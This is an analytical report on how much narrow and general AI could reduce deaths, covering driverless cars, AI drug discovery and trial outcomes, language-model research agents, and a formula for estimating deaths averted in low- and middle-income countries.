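The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2023* estimates that road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, slightly fewer than in the global burden figures. A driverless car is narrow but agentic, so any lives it saves count as a benefit of narrow AI but not of tool AI. Advisory systems depend on someone reading an alert and deciding whether to trust it, whereas a driverless car's software both predicts a collision and applies the brakes.

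Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over their first 7.1 million miles without a human driver, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas, according to a 2024 analysis by Kusano and colleagues. A later analysis of 56.7 million miles found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 99 percent). Waymo researchers led both studies. An analysis with the insurer Swiss Re, also co-written by Waymo staff, found a similar reduction in injury claims.

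These comparisons are not randomised either. The cars drove mostly on city streets in a few places with little snow, and the researchers had to adjust the human figures for location and for crashes that drivers never reported. The difference is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. Evidence on deaths takes much longer to collect, because human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer.

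The number of lives driverless cars can save is limited mainly by where they are available. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, 3 percent of the world total. Even if driverless cars prevented 85 percent of them, world road deaths would fall by less than 3 percent. About nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, where many victims are on foot or on motorcycles and few people could afford a driverless car.

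### What limits spread in poorer countries

Electricity and internet access are the most basic constraints. Iyer notes in *How AI can help bridge healthcare gaps worldwide* that Africa has more than 18 percent of the world's people but only 1.3 percent of its data storage, and that many Africans lack reliable mobile internet. Narrow systems can sometimes work around these limits. The Nigerian X-ray kit mostly fits in a backpack, takes about 200 images on one battery and can recharge from a solar panel. The fetal monitors in Malawi, by contrast, sent their data to a server in Houston, according to MEDizzy Journal's *PeriWatch Vigilance Deployed in Malawi*.

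Existing equipment and local politics can be just as limiting. Only 8 of Nagpur's 33 private X-ray laboratories took part in the programme. Some laboratories saved images in a format the software could not read, and owners worried about giving an outside company control of their computers. Initial opposition to the software from the local radiologists' association kept out the other 25 laboratories. The association eventually agreed, but too late for the programme.

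Finding more patients also creates work for other staff. Kudymowa argues in *What does AI progress mean for health systems* that AI often moves a bottleneck rather than removing it, because screening can identify patients faster than clinics can treat them. In Delhi, each confirmed case took about 19 laboratory tests. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges*, only 54 percent of tuberculosis diagnoses worldwide in 2024 involved a rapid test. More capable AI would not supply the missing tests, though it might help clinics decide who needs them most.

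Systems introduced in pilots also need funding after the pilot ends. *AI in the Labour Ward* (Ajayi and Nwankwo, 2026), which discusses whether Nigeria should adopt Malawi's fetal monitors, recommends budgeting from the start for licences, replacement devices, training and supervision. The US Agency for International Development funded the Nigerian X-ray programme. In 2025 the US government dismantled the agency and ended 79 percent of its tuberculosis awards, and international donor funding for the disease fell by 14 percent. A World Health Organization official quoted by CIDRAP sees no clear effect on tuberculosis figures yet. Domestic funding has risen, including in 13 of the 23 countries most exposed to the cuts.

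## The record in biomedical research and drug development

Screening and advice can only steer people towards existing treatments. Most patients with pancreatic cancer or dementia need treatments that nobody has found yet, and the developers' boldest promises are about AI that would find them. So far, narrow systems have made most of AI's contributions to medical research, and few of those have reached patients. By November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

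### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes how the target behaves, then adjust the compound until it is potent, stable and not obviously toxic. After tests in animals, phase 1 trials check safety and dosage in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups. A regulator then reviews the results.

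The table gives averages for the US market between 2000 and 2018, from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). Stages overlap, so each time runs from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Months | Cost (millions of dollars) | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68.0% |
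| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 21.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 89.3 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88.3% |
| All stages | 117.1 | 131.8 | 8.5% |

A drug that succeeds at every stage costs an average of $173 million to develop, including studies after approval. The average rises to $516 million per approved drug when the cost of failed drugs is included, and to $879 million after adding the returns companies could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

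Development takes longer than the table suggests, partly because the table leaves out the search for a target. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the time from identifying a target to approval at 10 to 15 years. Clinical development has also become slower, taking a median of 10 years in 2025. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and collects data on them, attributes this to slow enrolment, longer trials and gaps between trials.

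The odds of approval have also worsened. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a drug entering phase 1 has a 12.5 percent chance of approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the chance at 6.7 percent for 2014 to 2023, when only 28 percent of drugs got through phase 2. Most drugs that fail in later trials fail because they do not work well enough, and fewer fail because they are unsafe.

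AI has clearly shortened only the work before human trials. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate ready for safety testing, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, and that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. These are the company's own figures, and its projects may not be typical. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a candidate reaches that stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

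### Faster discovery compared with better odds

A programme that matches the averages in the table lasts 117 months. If AI halves the laboratory stage, the total falls by about 16 months, or 13 percent. If clinical development takes ten years, as it now typically does, the saving is only 10 percent. Even if the laboratory stage took no time, a drug would still need seven years on the older figures and ten on the newer ones. That is most or all of the five to ten years in which Amodei expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology.

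The 16 months still matter. If a drug saves 10,000 lives a year, getting it to patients 16 months earlier saves about 13,000 people. But that gain comes only once per drug, while a higher success rate produces drugs that would otherwise never have existed.

To compare the two, suppose that the industry starts 100 average programmes every year for 30 years.

| Change | Months to approval | Approvals per 100 programmes | Approvals within 30 years |
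|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 8.5 | 172 |
| Laboratory stage takes half as long | 101 | 8.5 | 183 |
| Phase 1 success rises from 60 to 75 percent | 117 | 10.6 | 214 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 36 to 50 percent | 117 | 11.8 | 240 |

Halving the laboratory stage yields 11 more drugs over the 30 years, and raising phase 2 success to 50 percent yields 68 more.

The example holds the number of programmes fixed. If discovery took half as long, the same chemists could start twice as many programmes and approvals could double, but companies would have to run twice as many trials. Multiplying Sertkaya and colleagues' averages for the size and number of trials gives roughly 6,000 participants per approved drug, including participants in trials of drugs that fail. Enrolment already slows development, so the extra candidates would probably have to wait for patients unless AI also picked better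 candidates.

Cheaper discovery would reduce the cost of developing a drug more than the time it takes. Laboratory and animal work makes up 7 percent of the direct spending on a successful drug, but 40 percent once failures and the cost of capital are included, because companies pay for this stage first and most candidates never reach the market.

### Protein structures and new antibiotics

AlphaFold is the best-known scientific achievement of narrow AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and chemists who know the shape can look for pockets where a drug might fit. Working out one structure by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the structure from the sequence of amino acids, partly by comparing the sequence with related ones in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch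 in the folded protein.

In a 2020 blind test of protein structure prediction, AlphaFold's typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. Boltz-2, an open model from 2025, estimates how tightly a drug will bind.

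These systems can greatly speed up the early search. In 2023, Insilico researchers used AlphaFold's predicted structure of CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer, to find a compound that binds to it. They found it in 30 days after making only seven compounds. It bound weakly and was far from being a medicine, but finding such a starting point is often slow.

Knowing a protein's structure helps chemists design a molecule to target it but does not show whether blocking that target will help patients. AlphaFold therefore helps most in the laboratory stage and does much less to improve the odds of success in phase 2 trials. It also depended on about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally over half a century and placed in a public database, and few other questions in biology have data as extensive and clean.

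Antibiotics are another promising use for narrow AI, because a laboratory can test quickly and cheaply whether a compound stops bacteria from growing. New antibiotics are needed because drug-resistant infections directly caused about 1.1 million deaths in 2021. In 2020, Stokes, Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. They used it to rank about 6,000 known compounds and tested 99 of the top ones, 51 of which worked. One of these, halicin, cured infections in mice and works differently from most existing antibiotics.

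Unlike that system, which screened existing molecules, newer ones can generate new molecules. In 2025, a team led by James Collins at MIT used generative models to propose more than 36 million compounds, most of which nobody had made before. Software filtered them for activity, toxicity and novelty, and chemists made 24. Seven of these killed bacteria selectively, and two worked in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*.

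No trial has shown that any of these compounds works in people. Discovery is also only part of the problem with antibiotics. Doctors keep new ones in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so sales are low, and a better discovery system, narrow or general, would not fix that. Achaogen, a US company, won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in 2018 and went bankrupt less than a year later.

### What AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

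The strongest evidence that AI-assisted research has saved lives concerns baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI proposed that it might treat Covid-19. They had searched a large map of relationships between drugs, proteins and diseases, which machine learning had helped build from the scientific literature. The British RECOVERY trial later randomised 8,156 hospital patients to receive baricitinib or not. Within 28 days, 12.4 percent of those on the drug had died, compared with 13.6 percent of the others, a difference of about one death for every 80 patients treated.

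Baricitinib reached Covid patients quickly because doctors already knew its dose and side effects, so the first stages of development were unnecessary. It is harder to say how many of the lives it saved should be credited to AI, because doctors were already interested in drugs that calm the immune system and someone might soon have tried baricitinib anyway.

New drugs have a shorter record. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 24 AI-generated molecules had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 of them (about 88 percent) had succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. With so few molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 percent. In phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, which is close to normal, but that figure comes from only ten molecules.

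*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the difference. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including its absorption and safety, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Another explanation is that AI companies have chosen easier problems. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

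More recent data show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher rate than similar programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programmes had completed phase 3 to compare.

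If more drugs pass phase 1 and the usual share of those pass phase 2, more drugs get through overall, so sceptics are mistaken when they treat the ordinary phase 2 results as a sign that AI has achieved nothing. In the 30-year example, raising phase 1 success to 75 percent yields 42 more approvals. Roland points out that phase 2 success would have fallen if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through phase 1. But across the whole industry, success rates did not change from the previous year.

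Several prominent AI drugs have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested the approach did not work well. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, but it did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so a few failures are weak evidence against the method.

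### The drugs furthest along

Three drugs with some claim to an AI origin had reached phase 3 or beyond by November 2026.

| Drug | Disease | Stage | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in March 2027 | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds for a known target |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3, results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 | Improved an antibody against a known target |
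| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 3, results expected in late 2029 | Picked the target and designed the molecule |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. In a phase 3 trial, it cleared the skin completely in 36.5 percent of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent for an existing pill that targets the same protein (Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*). Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, has results from nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

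Zasocitinib is a doubtful example of an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research has said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug". The drug treats psoriasis, which rarely kills, so its approval would help patients but barely reduce avoidable deaths.

Rentosertib, a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test of AI and its effect on deaths. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the decline but do not reverse it. Insilico's software combined genetic and protein data from scarred tissue with published research to rank possible targets, and ranked TNIK, a protein, first. A separate generative system then designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical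 and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the target to choosing a candidate. Each program had a specific job and people decided what to do with the results, so rentosertib is mainly a product of narrow tools.

The phase 2a trial, which *AI Meets IPF* describes from the company's side, involved 71 patients at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, three groups of 18 took different doses and 17 patients took a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took the highest dose once a day (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

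The two groups differed by about 119 millilitres, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few patients. Combining the two published intervals gives a rough range from slightly below zero to about 245 millilitres, so chance could explain the whole difference. The headline result also comes from the best of three doses, and selecting the best dose tends to exaggerate an effect. Lung capacity is a surrogate outcome, and nobody yet knows whether the drug helps patients live longer.

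The phase 3 trial should settle some of this. Researchers dosed the first patient in September 2026 and plan to follow 320 patients for a year. If all goes well, Insilico hopes for approval in September 2030. The company identified the target at the end of 2019, so even this prominent example of rapid discovery would take nearly 11 years, near the bottom of the usual range of 10 to 15. AI probably saved one to two and a half years.

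### Language models as research agents

General AI entered biomedical research later than narrow AI. Since 2025, several teams have used language models as agents that read papers, propose hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse the results. Laboratory tests have supported a few of the agents' hypotheses.

In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Zou and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, one copy of GPT-4o acted as lead scientist and ran meetings with other copies that acted as specialists. The human researchers asked for new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the Covid-19 virus. The agents chose to modify four known nanobodies and wrote much of the code to do it. Their method relied on three specialised programs. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, suggested mutations; a version of AlphaFold predicted how each nanobody would attach to the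 virus; and Rosetta, which is based largely on physics, estimated how strongly it would bind.

People wrote only about 1 percent of the words in the meetings, but they set the goal and made and tested the nanobodies. Of 92 designs, two bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus. That is a useful result for a few days of computer work. But nobody has tested the nanobodies as a treatment, and the study did not compare the agents with a human expert using the same three programs.

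Another system, Robin, handled more of the research cycle. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading the literature, Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and listed drugs that might do this. Human researchers tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment and proposed a second set of drugs. The best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. Language models did the reasoning and used ordinary data-analysis software, with no specialised biological AI comparable to AlphaFold. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and researchers had already suggested related drugs for other forms of macular degeneration.

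In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells, a common step in research. The model designed batches of experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, it had cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40 percent. Staff prepared the chemicals, kept the equipment running and improved some of the procedures.

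This is the closest of the three to Amodei's "virtual biologist", because the agent learned from its own experiments. Its problem was also unusually convenient, since the robots could quickly measure the output of thousands of reactions, and a bad recipe cost little and harmed no one.

Few of these projects show how much the agent improved on what people would have done. A small exception is a Stanford study of liver scarring by Guan, Peltz and colleagues (2025). Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents based on its Gemini model, suggested three types of drug target, and drugs for two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. The researchers picked two other targets themselves, and drugs for those did not reduce scarring. Five choices are far too few to show that the agents are better, but more studies could make the same comparison.

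### Mathematics without a laboratory

General models have achieved far more in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that presented solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

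These results are strong evidence that general models can produce new ideas. Medicine differs in how people find out whether an idea is right. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is extremely quick to verify, and a computer can check a proof line by line. In mathematics, a model can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work.

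OpenAI's model had about 4,000 problems to try, and each failure used only computing time. Putting 4,000 drugs through phase 1 trials alone would cost about $28 billion at Sertkaya and colleagues' average, and many thousands of people would have to take the drugs. The results would also come slowly, because testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes about five years.

A mathematical proof follows from axioms, but nobody can deduce from published papers whether blocking TNIK slows scarring in human lungs, because that depends on facts about the body that nobody has measured. Better reasoning can still help researchers choose experiments and notice connections across fields. Developers and critics disagree about how far it could reduce the number of experiments. Developers expect AI to invent better methods of measurement, while critics think the shortage of data will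 hold it back.

### Substitutes or complements

Narrow and general systems mostly complement each other in this field. In the Virtual Lab, GPT-4o chose which nanobodies to modify, a task AlphaFold could not have done, while AlphaFold predicted protein shapes more accurately than GPT-4o could have. The designs would probably have been worse without AlphaFold, whereas a computational biologist could have run the same three programs without GPT-4o, though more slowly. So far, general AI has mainly replaced some of the skilled labour of using narrow tools. This makes research faster and cheaper but has not yet produced a treatment that people could not have found without general AI.

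General systems that now complement narrow ones could, however, come to replace them, as has already happened in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. General models might similarly learn to predict protein structures or toxicity as well as specialised programs do. They could also build narrow tools by writing the code and choosing the training data, which would let a laboratory without AI specialists get a tool made for its own problem.

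Investors are funding both narrow and general systems. According to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, in 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that builds on AlphaFold, raised $5 billion, the company behind the Boltz models raised $110 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI both moved into biotechnology. Dogum, who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, welcomes the investment but is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

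Both kinds of AI could help most by choosing better drug targets, because phase 2 trials, which test whether acting on the target helps patients, fail more often than any other stage. General models plausibly have an advantage, since judging a target means weighing genetics, animal studies, past trials and patients' records together. But no drug aimed at a target chosen by a general agent appears to have completed a phase 2 trial. Rentosertib is the leading test of a target chosen by a narrow system, and its phase 3 results are three years away.

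## Estimating the share of avoidable deaths that narrow AI could address

Trials and field programmes show what particular AI systems did in particular places. Researchers need a model to estimate from these results what share of the 15.6 million avoidable deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries narrow AI could address, and the estimate depends heavily on their assumptions.

### Published estimates

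In *The socio-economic impact of AI in healthcare*, Biundo, Pease and colleagues (2020) estimated that AI could save about 400,000 lives a year in the European Union, one of the largest published figures. The consultancy Deloitte produced the study for MedTech Europe, which represents medical device makers, with funding from Intel, Johnson & Johnson, Medtronic and ResMed. For each use of AI, the team multiplied a published effect on mortality by the yearly deaths from the condition.

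| Use of AI | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|
| Wearable devices | 298,000–313,000 |
| Monitoring of patients | 39,000–42,000 |
| Medical imaging | 36,000–41,000 |
| Personalised apps | 6,000–7,000 |
| Total | 380,000–403,000 |

The total of 400,000 lives is almost 9 percent of the roughly 4.6 million deaths in the EU each year at the time. Wearables account for more than three-quarters of it, but Biundo and colleagues give a separate figure for only one wearable application, predicting falls, which they estimate would save 1,800 lives. They list six others, including heart failure prediction and glucose monitoring, without saying how many lives each would save. Nobody outside the team can therefore check the basis for some 300,000 of the 400,000 lives.

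The study's figures that can be checked look high. It credits AI with saving up to 16,000 of the 85,000 Europeans who die of breast cancer each year, or 19 percent. MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, found that 12 percent fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds when AI was used, a difference that could be due to chance, and it did not measure deaths. Its supporting evidence includes a claim that software interpreted mammogram results with 99 percent accuracy, but that number appears to come from research in which software extracted findings from written reports rather than from the scans. The study attributes another 20,000 lives saved to an app that checks whether patients take their pills, and the main evidence listed for the app's effect is a news article about a small study.

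The total also simply adds up the four categories, so it counts a heart patient twice if a wearable saves them in March and a pill reminder saves them in June. Biundo and colleagues do say that their figures show potential rather than net benefit and leave out the cost of adopting the technology.

Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health. Landscape review to identify promising areas for impact* is more cautious. For the funder Coefficient Giving, the research group compiled a list of 258 organisations that use AI in health care and, in late 2025, built rough cost-effectiveness models for some of them. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities did not publish the estimates for individual organisations or try to separate the effect of AI from that of the accompanying equipment and training, so the review does not estimate the total number of lives AI could save.

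Most of the modelled benefit came from treating more patients, and less from greater accuracy. For example, in a hypothetical district, 5,000 people need a scan and 2 percent of them are ill, but the only radiologist has time for 1,000 scans and spots 80 percent of cases. The radiologist therefore finds 16 patients. Using software to raise accuracy to 90 percent would increase that to 18, while using it to double the number of scans at the original accuracy would increase it to 32. In a rich country where everyone already gets a scan, software could help only by improving accuracy.

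The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a charity that works with governments in poorer countries, starts from Kruk and colleagues' estimate of five million deaths from poor-quality care. CHAI's *AI for Health* limits AI's role to the share of these deaths "tied to diagnostic accuracy and clinical decision support". This restriction is sensible, but CHAI does not estimate how large that share is.

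Newer models are more transparent but still lack direct evidence on deaths. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a 2026 model of warning software in intensive care, assumes that the software flags 55 percent of the relevant patients and that a flag cuts their risk of death by 15 percent, which implies about 8 percent fewer deaths (0.55 × 0.15). The 15 percent comes from studies in which specialist doctors supervised intensive care, sometimes remotely, because evidence on the software was too limited. Unlike the software, these doctors could also decide what to do. When Yin and colleagues pooled trials of predictive alerts on ordinary wards, the result was compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm.

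### A formula and its ceilings

A simple formula makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. For any category of avoidable deaths,

deaths averted = *D* × *f* × *r* × *s*

where

- *D* is the number of deaths in the category;
- *f*, the fixable share, is the share of those deaths caused by an error or gap that AI can act on;
- *r*, the reach, is the share of those patients whose care includes the AI;
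- *s*, the rescue rate, is the share of those errors that the AI gets corrected in time to save the patient's life.

These categories limit how many deaths AI could avert through health care, however capable it is. Poor-quality care accounts for 5.0 million of the 15.6 million avoidable deaths, so a perfect system that only improved the care people already receive could avert at most 32 percent of them. If it also reached the 3.6 million people who died without receiving care, the maximum would be 55 percent. Public health measures or wider policy could have prevented the remaining 45 percent.

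Realistic figures are far below these ceilings because the formula multiplies three fractions. If AI can act on 30 percent of the deaths from poor-quality care, reaches half of those patients and saves a tenth of the ones it reaches, it averts 75,000 deaths a year, or 0.5 percent of all avoidable deaths. If the three inputs are 60, 80 and 50 percent, it averts 1.2 million, or 8 percent. The results differ by a factor of 16, although neither set of inputs looks extreme.

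### Evidence for the inputs on poor-quality care

The best evidence on the fixable share comes from research on why health workers give poor care. The World Bank's *Improving Effective Coverage in Health* compares what workers do with what the treatment protocol requires and divides the shortfall into three gaps. The knowledge gap covers steps the worker does not know. The structural gap covers steps for which the clinic lacks drugs or equipment. The effort gap covers steps the worker knows and could carry out but does not.

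In a summary published by CGD, a think tank on global development, the World Bank researchers report that two-thirds of poor-quality care has causes other than low effort. If gaps in knowledge and structural problems each account for half of that two-thirds, knowledge gaps explain about a third of poor-quality care. Advice can close a knowledge gap, which supports a fixable share of about 0.3. Advice might also close some of the effort gap by reminding workers of steps they would have skipped, which would raise the share to about 0.6.

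Both figures are generous estimates because they describe steps missed in consultations, and the missed steps that kill patients may be of a different kind. Kruk and colleagues also count patients who drop out of treatment as receiving poor-quality care, and a better diagnosis does not return them to treatment.

Narrow AI can sometimes address a structural gap that advice cannot. Rethink Priorities has estimated that substandard and fake malaria drugs may kill about 100,000 people a year in sub-Saharan Africa. A language model that recommends the right malaria drug does not help a patient whose tablets contain too little of it. RxAll, a company founded in Nigeria, sells a handheld scanner that checks a medicine's chemical make-up against a library of more than 300 drugs. But the scanner costs $6,000 plus $300 a month, which is a lot for a small pharmacy.

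No study estimates the fixable share for narrow systems as a whole. Narrow AI exists for heart traces, X-rays, labour monitoring and some other tasks, but most consultations involve none of these. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 for this share assumes that narrow tools could cover between a third and nearly all of the knowledge gap.

Any estimate of reach is mostly a guess about the future. South Asia has 1.9 million of the 5.0 million deaths from poor-quality care, so the total depends more on what India, Pakistan and Bangladesh adopt than on pilots in Africa. Simpler AI has spread further in poor countries so far. Rethink Priorities confirmed work in low- and middle-income countries for 39 of 72 organisations with less advanced technology, and for 25 of the 73 most likely to use language models or similar systems. A reach of 0.5 to 0.8 would take many years and a lot of money.

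The evidence is weakest for the rescue rate. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a 2026 review, finds that data on how AI affects illness and death remain limited. Two trials give a rough idea of the range. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya made 13 percent fewer treatment errors when they used a language model. If correcting an error saved the patient three-quarters of the time, the rescue rate would be about 0.1. In the Taiwanese trial of AI-read electrocardiograms, high-risk patients were 31 percent less likely to die when their doctors received an alert. If 60 percent of the deaths among such patients were fixable, the alerts would have prevented about half of the fixable deaths, for a rescue rate of 0.5.

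The true rate could also be lower than 0.1. A later trial by the same Taiwanese group found no effect on deaths. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues found that a language model's advice barely changed the number of errors, and about a third of its suggestions would have made the care plan worse. Deaths caused by bad advice must be subtracted from the total, so a poor system could have a negative rescue rate.

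### People who receive no care, and prevention

AI can help people who never see a health worker if it makes diagnosis cheap enough to take to them. According to Harvard Medical School, the Lancet Commission on Diagnostics estimated that diagnosing more people with any of six conditions could avoid 1.1 million early deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. PATH's *The Future of Diagnostics* (2026) repeats and rounds this estimate, and puts the benefits at 1.4 to 24 times the cost.

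Little of this depends on AI. The six conditions are diabetes, high blood pressure, HIV, tuberculosis, and hepatitis B and syphilis in pregnant women. Health workers diagnose most of them with a blood test or a blood pressure cuff, and software cannot replace a missing test strip. Think Global Health, citing the World Health Organization, reports that only 1 percent of primary care clinics have basic diagnostic capacity.

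Tuberculosis is the main exception, because software can read a portable X-ray. The disease kills about a million people a year, and Kruk and colleagues attribute roughly half of its treatable deaths to people not using care. That makes about 500,000 of the 3.6 million deaths in this category, or 14 percent. A fixable share of 0.1 to 0.15 is therefore reasonable for narrow systems. The upper limit for all tools is 0.3, which assumes that all of the commission's 1.1 million deaths occurred among people without care and that AI could help avert every one.

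Once screening reaches someone with tuberculosis, the chance of saving that person's life is fairly high. *Quantifying gaps in the tuberculosis care cascade in Brazil*, a modelling study, finds that eliminating delays before diagnosis would cut deaths by 63.5 percent. In the simulated campaign used earlier to estimate deaths averted in Nigeria, screening 30 percent of the population cut deaths by 12 percent, which implies a rescue rate of about 0.4. Reaching people is harder, and in Delhi's slums fewer than one resident in ten had an X-ray.

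AI can help least with preventable deaths, because governments already know that tobacco taxes, clean fuel and safer roads avert many of them. It can still help to detect outbreaks, target inspections or encourage people to change their habits. Rethink Priorities considers outbreak detection promising but finds little evidence that earlier alerts lead to faster action. In its models, apps that try to change patients' behaviour had small effects that tended to fade. All the inputs for prevention in the table are assumptions.

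The table shows the formula's results for narrow systems alone and for all non-agentic tools, including language models. In every row, a person decides what to do with the output, so the table excludes driverless cars, even though they are narrow.

| Category and kind of AI | Fixable share | Reach | Rescue rate | Deaths averted a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor-quality care (5.0 million), narrow | 0.1–0.3 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.1–0.5 | 25,000–600,000 |
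| Poor-quality care, all tools | 0.3–0.6 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.1–0.5 | 75,000–1,200,000 |
| No care (3.6 million), narrow | 0.1–0.15 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 14,400–162,000 |
| No care, all tools | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 14,400–324,000 |
| Prevention (7.0 million), narrow | 0.02–0.05 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.1–0.3 | 4,200–52,500 |
| Prevention, all tools | 0.05–0.15 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.1–0.3 | 10,500–157,500 |
| **Total, narrow** | | | | **43,600–814,500** |
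| **Total, all tools** | | | | **99,900–1,681,500** |

Narrow systems would avert between 0.3 and 5 percent of avoidable deaths, and all tools between 0.6 and 11 percent. The extremes are unlikely, since they require every input to be at its lowest or highest at once. Because the estimate multiplies its inputs, a fair middle value is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the low and high figures. The middle values for the three categories add up to about 190,000 deaths averted a year for narrow systems, or 1.2 percent of avoidable deaths, and 410,000 for all tools, or 2.6 percent.

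By these middle values, slightly more than half of the deaths that AI tools could avert can be averted only with general models ((410,000 − 190,000) / 410,000 = 54 percent). That share depends almost entirely on the assumption that narrow tools can act on far fewer errors than language models can. If developers built a narrow tool for every common error, the share would fall towards zero. No trial has compared the two kinds of tool in a way that would settle the question.

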